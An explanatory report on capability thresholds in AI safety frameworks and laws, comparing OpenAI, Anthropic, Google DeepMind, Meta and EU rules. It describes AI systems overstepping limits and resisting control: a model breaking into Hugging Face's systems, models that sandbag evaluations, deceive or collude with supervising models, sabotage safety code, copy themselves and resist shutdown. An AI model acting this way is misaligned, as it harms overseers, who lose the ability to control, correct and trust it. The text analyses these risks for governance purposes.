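# Capability Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks and Laws: What Measurable Definitions of Risk Cover and Omit

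## What is a capability threshold, and how did it become the basis of AI safety rules?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a company's policy or a law requires further safeguards, a review or a halt. AI developers set thresholds for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. They define the thresholds before any model reaches them, in documents usually called safety frameworks, and test new models against them. Rules in the European Union, California and New York now build on these frameworks.

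One of the better-known thresholds comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The framework puts a model at the "High" level in biology and chemistry if the model can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to be "counterfactual", meaning that it goes beyond what the same person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The next level up, "Critical", applies to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI has since said that it is rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite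 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version is still a useful example because the steps around its threshold resemble those in other companies' policies.

### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI starts from a threat model, a description of how a model's ability could lead to a specific severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In this threat model, some people outside any government would carry out a biological or chemical attack if they knew how, so a model that supplied the know-how would make such attacks more likely and more frequent. Attackers also need laboratories and sensitive materials, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that access to these remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. The threshold covers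 the know-how, which is the part a model could supply.

The next step is capability evaluations, which test what a model can do to provide evidence of whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI tests for help with five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tests cover tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory process and using tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. The company runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and for each test it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. A high score doesn't establish that a novice could use the model to make a real weapon, so OpenAI also has slower "deep dives", which may include probing by human experts, wet-lab studies and assessments by outside evaluators. It prioritises biological tests over chemical ones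 because biological threats could be worse, and it treats the results as indicators for both.

A model can score low on a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because the testers failed to draw that ability out. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks), and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), testers should also try fine-tuning it (training it further), because an attacker with the weights could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better techniques after a model's release.

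Testing a version of a model that rarely refuses requests separates the model's ability from its propensity, or what it tends to do. A model that declines every question about pathogens can still cross the biology threshold, because someone may find a way around the refusals. For some other dangers, propensity matters as much as ability. OpenAI's definition of "sandbagging", when a model performs very differently in an evaluation than under real conditions, covers both ability and propensity. A model that could hide its skill but never does would cause testers much less trouble than one that often does.

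The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or recommend a deep dive. The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so no single score decides the outcome. In a case from August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI paused some of its work because of this conclusion, even though it was much weaker than a finding that the model had the ability.

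If a model is rated "High" in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft to a stated standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use to catch attackers in time, or restricting access to trusted people. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. At "Critical", safeguards are also required during development. OpenAI had not worked out what those would be when it wrote the framework, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

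A capability threshold is part of an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a given level of ability, the developer applies a given set of safeguards or stops. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that fixing the trigger in advance keeps developers from building safeguards too early or too late. (The Forum is an industry association whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be safe to release, but the developer must now show that its safeguards are good enough, which is judged separately and by its own standard.

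### How much help is "meaningful"?

The biology threshold is based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person could use. The size of the uplift therefore depends on which tools are included in the comparison. In a hypothetical case, a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 5% with AI models that anyone can already download, and 6% with a new model. The new model adds five percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only one compared with the models already available.

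Developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's threshold uses a 2021 baseline. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model. Microsoft measures uplift over the tools and information currently available, including openly downloadable models. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep," in which each new model adds too little risk to count but the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it becomes more outdated every year, and a developer that keeps it could fall behind rivals with looser safeguards.

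The companies' definitions also differ in details that are easy to miss. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares their wording. OpenAI's "High" level concerns help in creating a known threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create or obtain such weapons *and deploy* them. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, describes a non-expert who can synthesise a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. On a literal reading, a model that could help a novice make a known toxin, but not spread it, would cross only OpenAI's threshold.

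None of the three wordings quantifies the help. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of the early frameworks. A prominent one is that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a given model offers "meaningfully improved assistance", the phrase in OpenAI's earlier framework. The British government had recommended a stricter standard, under which several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. By that standard, "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to individual judgment.

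### What else a threshold could measure

Thresholds can be based on things other than capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. The four types differ in how closely what they measure is tied to the harm that people want to prevent.

A compute threshold, based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, is the least direct measure of risk. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer can calculate this figure without testing the model. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability, because they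 can let a small model do what once required a large one. A compute limit may therefore miss a small dangerous model and include a large harmless one. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

At the other end, a risk threshold directly limits the probability and size of the harm, rather than a proxy for them. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The difficulty is estimating the probability. Aviation has long records, and the ways aircraft fail are well understood, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. Proposals for reform differ on whether estimates could be good enough without such data.

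A capability threshold falls between the two. It is set at an ability presumed to be unacceptably dangerous without protective measures, so what a model can do serves as a proxy for risk. It leaves out many other factors that affect whether harm occurs, such as who will have access to the model and what they will connect it to.

Outcome-based thresholds are meant to restore some of this. Meta, the owner of Facebook, starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then describes threat scenarios that could lead to that outcome, such as small groups of these people consistently carrying out complex laboratory protocols, and assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one. The proxy is the model's contribution to a scenario, which leaves open how likely anyone is to attempt it. In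 practice, this approach differs little from a capability threshold. Meta also lists the abilities a scenario would need, such as PhD-level proficiency in biology, and METR counts Meta's framework among those with capability thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise because they are more closely linked to risk than compute is, and easier for developers to measure than risk. The argument is sensible, but it rests heavily on convenience and comes from an association of companies that had already adopted these thresholds. Thresholds came to be based on capability rather than risk largely because people knew, more or less, how to test for capability.

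### From company policy to law

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Language models were then little more than chat programs, and the company wanted rules for dangers that had not yet appeared. Anthropic (2026) recalls that it built the policy on if-then commitments and grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", each stricter than the one before. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and beyond mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what more capable models would involve.

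Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that laws might draw on it. It also expected to use the thresholds to warn others. When a model reached one, the company would show its evidence to other developers and to governments and urge them to act too. This mattered most for the highest levels, where Anthropic doubted that any company could provide the protection alone.

Other developers quickly copied the approach. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with a framework built around "Critical Capability Levels". In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Pistillo, they agreed to assess the risks of their models, to define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without adequate mitigation, and to publish frameworks by the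 next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A footnote allowed them to define thresholds by deployment context as well as by capability. Seventeen Chinese developers made voluntary commitments of their own, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, METR had listed twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The exceptions were the policies from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

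By then the idea had also entered law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign commit to defining "systemic risk tiers" in advance. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework. Each defines the danger differently, but companies can treat the definitions together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules and uses "systemic" for the risks under both.

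Anthropic has since become less confident in capability thresholds. When it published the third version of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had approached some thresholds, and the company could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

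The new laws adopted the form of the frameworks and left much of the content to the companies. California requires each developer to describe the thresholds it uses. Signatories of the European code also define their own tiers, which must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though they may also include propensities and estimates of risk. OpenAI applies a similar condition earlier, when it decides which dangers to track fully. One of its five criteria is that evaluations can closely follow the potential for harm. Measurability matters because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger a safeguard, and a vague one invites argument just when a company wants to release a model. But requiring it also makes the rule's reach depend on the state of testing, so the rule may miss dangers that no test detects.

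## How do developers decide which dangers get a threshold?

Measurability is one of five criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to test for. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two groups. Tracked Categories have thresholds. OpenAI tests for these abilities at each deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. Research Categories, which have no thresholds, cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria. OpenAI studies these abilities, works on better tests for them and may later move them to the tracked group. It handles other risks through its ordinary policies.

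The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all of these conditions:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
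2. Measurable: OpenAI can build, or take over from others, tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in harm that meets OpenAI's definition of "severe", with its figures for casualties and economic losses.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could cause it.
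5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A risk must meet every criterion to get a threshold. A risk that could kill a great many people doesn't get one if nobody can design a test for it, while a much smaller risk can if it meets all the criteria.

Under the second criterion, OpenAI only has to be able to build the tests, so in principle a category could qualify before any test exists. In practice the company seems to want more, since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". The tests also have to measure capabilities that are closely tied to the harm. This suits a danger that is limited mainly by people's lack of skill, but it is less suited to one that depends on what a model tends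 to do or on how millions of people react to it.

The fifth criterion excludes harms that build up slowly, unless there is no feasible way to undo them. The exclusion would apply even if a perfect test for the harm existed.

OpenAI keeps some discretion in applying these criteria. It calls its assessment "holistic", and where it finds a real risk of severe harm, it says only that it "may decide" to monitor the capability. The assessment draws on academic researchers, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models for the Tracked Categories. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of the criteria.

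### Three dangers that pass

OpenAI's framework addresses each criterion for biology, though not one by one. Its threat model describes the causal path, its five-stage tests measure the capability, and it counts help beyond the tools of 2021 as net new. On severity and remedy, OpenAI estimates that spreading the ability to create a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, and that society has few safeguards available. The weakest step is the claim that the tests "closely track" the danger, because they mostly cover knowledge and planning, which are only part of what an attack requires.

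Cyberattacks already exist, so the case for including cybersecurity depends more on the detailed definition of "net new". At the "High" level, OpenAI is concerned about the volume of attacks. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had suspected that Astra reached this level, and *Path to Astra*, which the company published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that it did. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in this category.

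Self-improvement differs from the other dangers. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, its effect on OpenAI's research equals that of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" once AI research is fully automated. OpenAI would recognise that stage either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by the pace of its own progress. To meet the pace test, OpenAI would have to make an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

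Neither level describes a severe harm. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities would arrive faster than it could find and control the dangers they bring, possibly including loss of control over the system itself. It says the consequences could be severe but are hard to predict. The concern is reasonable, but the route from the measured ability to mass harm is much less specific than for biology. OpenAI evidently accepts an indirect route when it considers the danger serious enough, which makes its handling of some other risks harder to explain by the criteria alone.

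### Nuclear weapons

The same revision moved nuclear and radiological capabilities down to a Research Category, the change to the list most clearly connected to measurement. Basic facts about nuclear weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to make a weapon work is classified, and OpenAI concludes that the subject "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". An evaluator must know what useful help with a bomb looks like to test whether a model provides it, and most people who have that knowledge are not free to share it with an AI company.

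Besides secrecy, OpenAI cites the physical barriers to building a nuclear bomb. A bomb-maker would need fissile material, specialised equipment and a way to solve the ballistics, which makes the threat less plausible whether or not anyone can test for it. OpenAI regards the physical barriers in biology as less of an obstacle. The demotion of nuclear risk therefore rests on both plausibility and testability, and the framework does not show how much each contributed.

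OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and tests how well they do. It can run these tests without access to secrets because they measure whether a model answers, not whether its answer would work. But the framework no longer has a threshold at which the company would have to strengthen its safeguards. Instead, it lists a "potential response", in which OpenAI would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI plans to prioritize nuclear research over radiological research because a nuclear weapon could do far more damage.

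### Models that act on their own

OpenAI split the earlier framework's Model Autonomy category into three parts and tracked only one, self-improvement. It made the other two Research Categories because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

One of them, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a cyberattack. The other, autonomous replication and adaptation, is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI requires the model to do this without using abilities that belong to a Tracked Category, so a model that spread by hacking into servers would presumably count under cybersecurity instead. This condition avoids counting a danger twice, but it leaves a rather narrow category, since hacking is an obvious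 way for a model to obtain computers it isn't supposed to have.

Two more Research Categories concern models that work against their overseers. Sandbagging, introduced above, would make the tests themselves unreliable. "Undermining safeguards" covers a model's deception, its collusion with the models meant to supervise it, and slow sabotage, such as planting weaknesses in safety code. OpenAI uses the Research Categories for abilities that need better threat models, but also for abilities that may cause no direct harm yet weaken the protections against the tracked dangers. The second description fits both sandbagging and undermining safeguards well. They are also the only two categories that OpenAI defines by "ability and propensity", whereas the Tracked Categories concern ability alone.

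If a model shows that it can or does undermine safeguards, OpenAI might require a safeguards case that holds up despite this, but only if the model has already reached "High" or "Critical" in a Tracked Category. Under the same condition, long-range autonomy might lead OpenAI to require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A deceptive model with modest skills in biology, hacking and AI research would trigger neither requirement. OpenAI might argue that such a model couldn't do much damage. That argument is sound as long as the Tracked Categories include every ability a deceptive model would need to cause a catastrophe.

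### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's earlier framework included persuasion, and the revision removed it altogether instead of making it a Research Category. OpenAI says that the framework concentrates on risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, that risks from persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. Apart from pointing to the definition of severe harm, it doesn't identify which of the five criteria persuasion fails, and it never mentions measurability when explaining the removal. The company also says that it continues to study the persuasive abilities of its models, which suggests that it can measure at least some of what it would need to.

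The argument from severity has some merit. A model that talks people into a false belief doesn't kill anyone by doing so, and thousands of deaths would follow only after further steps, each taken by people who could have acted otherwise. But self-improvement would also lead to harm on that scale only through further steps, and OpenAI admits that it can't predict them well.

The appeal to society is a weaker reason for exclusion. None of the five criteria concerns who can solve a problem. OpenAI's plans for the tracked dangers also depend on society. They include work on better public policy and pandemic preparedness for biology, and on better cyberdefence policy for hacking. OpenAI still keeps a threshold for its own models in those areas.

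OpenAI addresses persuasion with other tools. It forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use in campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that works on showing where digital content came from, and has supported bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, lists this change first among his criticisms: "Key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded". (He notes that some of his complaints about OpenAI also apply to other developers.) If OpenAI tracked persuasion, it could not release a model that crossed the threshold until the safeguards were good enough. Under a usage policy, it can act against people who misuse a model, but no finding about the model's ability obliges it to do anything. In OpenAI's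 favour, a threshold pegged to thousands of deaths might never have been reached, while a ban on political manipulation applies to small cases now. That supports having the ban, but OpenAI could have had a threshold as well.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI chose these categories for models weaker than the ones it now builds. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI promised in August 2026 to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, used the milder word "evolve" and gave no date. The company said the changes would bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment and reflect what future models can do.

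No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI still used the existing framework when it rated Astra in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before its release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that deals with its legal duties and doesn't replace the existing framework.

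The plans in the August post concern the protections around a model: monitoring, alignment and security. The post announces no change to the five criteria or the list of categories, and it does not mention persuasion. However, the new practices avoid one limit of that list. Under the 2025 text, a Research Category such as long-range autonomy had its main effect once a model was "High" in something else. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluation. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. This requirement depends on general capability, so OpenAI does not first have to show that the model has reached a threshold in biology or hacking.

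A more recent proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, goes further in the same direction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to share a set of capability limits and to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass one. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. The test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor the model.

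A perplexity limit would not require anyone to decide in advance which danger matters, so it could cover an unforeseen risk, provided that risk grows with general ability. But perplexity is a very weak indicator of what a model could do to people. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. The proposal is separate from the promised rewrite and does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

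### What other developers track

Google DeepMind made the opposite decision on persuasion five months after OpenAI removed it. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for "harmful manipulation". The company uses these levels as thresholds, marking the capabilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. A model would reach the new level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially as they interact with it in specified high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

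Google DeepMind thus kept a severity condition and decided that manipulation could meet it. The two companies may not mean the same thing by "severe", since Flynn and colleagues don't quantify it. "Expected harm" is also an easier condition for manipulation to meet than OpenAI's, because it averages over possible outcomes. On a natural reading, it can include a small influence on a very large number of people, even if there is no single moment when disaster occurs.

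Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation before it had finished working out how to test for it. Flynn and colleagues write that the threshold builds on earlier research into what makes AI manipulation work, and that the company will keep investing in ways to "better understand and measure" the risk. A developer can therefore set a threshold while its tests are still immature, though it is less certain whether such a threshold would ever trigger anything.

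Google DeepMind and OpenAI are closer in how they handle models that resist control. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework took an exploratory approach, with warning levels for a model that begins to reason deceptively. The September 2025 update instead added procedures to the levels for AI research. The company reasoned that a model able to accelerate that research will probably work inside its own development process, where actions nobody directed could do great damage. At the advanced research levels, it now reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before an outside launch. Like OpenAI in 2025, it mostly examines a model's intentions only after the model has reached a threshold for something else.

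In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains to catch less extreme risks sooner. These are easy to confuse with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which are the dangers OpenAI watches most closely. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are a stage below its critical levels. A lower level makes it less likely that a company will notice a danger only when a model is already close to the top threshold.

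Developers agree most on weapons and hacking. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, and Meta's framework both set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked at twelve companies and found that frameworks tend to concentrate on predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

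| Risk area | OpenAI (April 2025) | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold at Anthropic (version 2.2) and Meta |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | A common category across frameworks |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold at Google DeepMind |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Commonly grouped with biological and chemical weapons |
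| Deceiving overseers or resisting control | Research only | Google DeepMind: exploratory warning levels, then added procedures at its AI research thresholds |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Absent | Threshold at Google DeepMind |

### How well the frameworks identify risks

Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, for a total of 780 judgments.

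The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does. On identifying risks, the part of the score closest to the choice of categories, the median was 16%, and a company combining the best existing practices would score only 47%.

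Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages measure whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, that scoring involves subjective judgment, and that a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. Low scores are also unsurprising when a field this young is compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's new levels. It is more useful for showing which parts almost all the frameworks lack than for ranking companies that are a few points apart.

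One of those parts is a definition of risk tolerance, meaning how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25% on it, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could check. OpenAI is more specific about the size of the harm, with figures for deaths and losses, but its framework gives no probability at which such a harm would become unacceptable. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. When companies don't publish a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment. OpenAI published a change log with its 2025 revision, although thezvi warns that it is incomplete.

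Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of things to find. OpenAI's five criteria can't fill that gap because they apply only to dangers that someone has already proposed. The first criterion requires an identifiable path to severe harm, so a danger that no one has yet described fails at this first step, before the question of how to measure it arises.

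## How do AI laws define catastrophic and systemic risk?

The European Union's AI Act starts from a broader idea of danger than OpenAI's five criteria do. The Act's term is "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its official online text, gives a definition with three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
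2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the many products that other companies build on it.

The definition has no minimum number of deaths and no list of weapons. The harm doesn't have to come from one event, and a risk can count even if nobody has a way to measure it. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives an explicitly open-ended list of examples, including major accidents, help with weapons, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. A recital is an introductory passage that helps people interpret an EU law but creates no duties of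 its own.

Most of the narrowing comes from the words "specific to". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the threshold rises as models improve. Suppose only the best models can help plan an attack on a power grid this year, but most cheap models can do it in two years. The danger would have grown, but on a literal reading it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. Although Recital 110 names bias, a developer can also argue that it isn't specific to advanced models, because much simpler software can reject job applicants unfairly.

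*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that this part of the definition is problematic because risks are quickly moving from models to the systems and agents built on them. A definition tied to the most advanced models, it argues, may be out of date before regulators can adapt. The paper compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lists categories of systemic risk without defining the term. The AI Act mostly selects models by their capabilities, while the platform law selects services by their reach, with its strictest duties starting at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

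The paper also proposes removing the condition about the EU market, because requiring harm to health, safety, security, rights or society already narrows the definition enough. In the meantime, it recommends guidance stating that "market impact" covers effects on fundamental rights as well as economic effects.

### Which models the European rules cover

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if technical tools and methods, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

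The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a law firm's copy of the text. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. Developers can contest the presumption, but they have to show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

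Designation gives the Commission more discretion than the presumption does. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the official criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore consider how widely people use a model, which a test of ability wouldn't measure.

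Under Recital 111, the limit should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models had asked for changes. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years. Their suggestions included a higher limit, a faster way to contest the presumption, and thresholds based on capability.

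These criteria classify models, not the dangers they pose, so a model can exceed the limit without posing any particular risk of a biological attack, for example. Once a model is in the class, its developer must identify which systemic risks it poses and keep them at an acceptable level.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Most of the large developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't listed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to prove it another way.

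That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to acquire or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
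- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A signatory must assess each of these risks, even one that doesn't meet the company's own criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the Code came out, but as a signatory it has to assess manipulation again.

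Signatories must also compile a list of other risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on a long set of examples, including privacy, discrimination, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power, and must consider past incidents and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. They then analyse each risk on the list and decide which are systemic.

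For this decision, the Code treats the three conditions in the Act's definition as essential. It adds six characteristics that strengthen the case but aren't required: the risk grows with the model's capability, grows with its reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. A slow and reversible harm lacks two of these characteristics but can still qualify under the Code, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion would exclude it.

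A developer must look for risks beyond the four specified ones, but it largely decides for itself which of them qualify. For example, it could consider concentration of power, conclude that the risk isn't specific to its model's high-impact capabilities, and stop assessing it. It can't exclude any of the four specified risks this way.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six types of risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024): offensive cybersecurity, weapons, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The digital rights group CDT (2024) thought this list favoured potentially severe dangers with little specific evidence behind them over existing harms to fundamental rights. It expected developers to prioritise whatever the Code named, even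 if the list wasn't meant to be complete.

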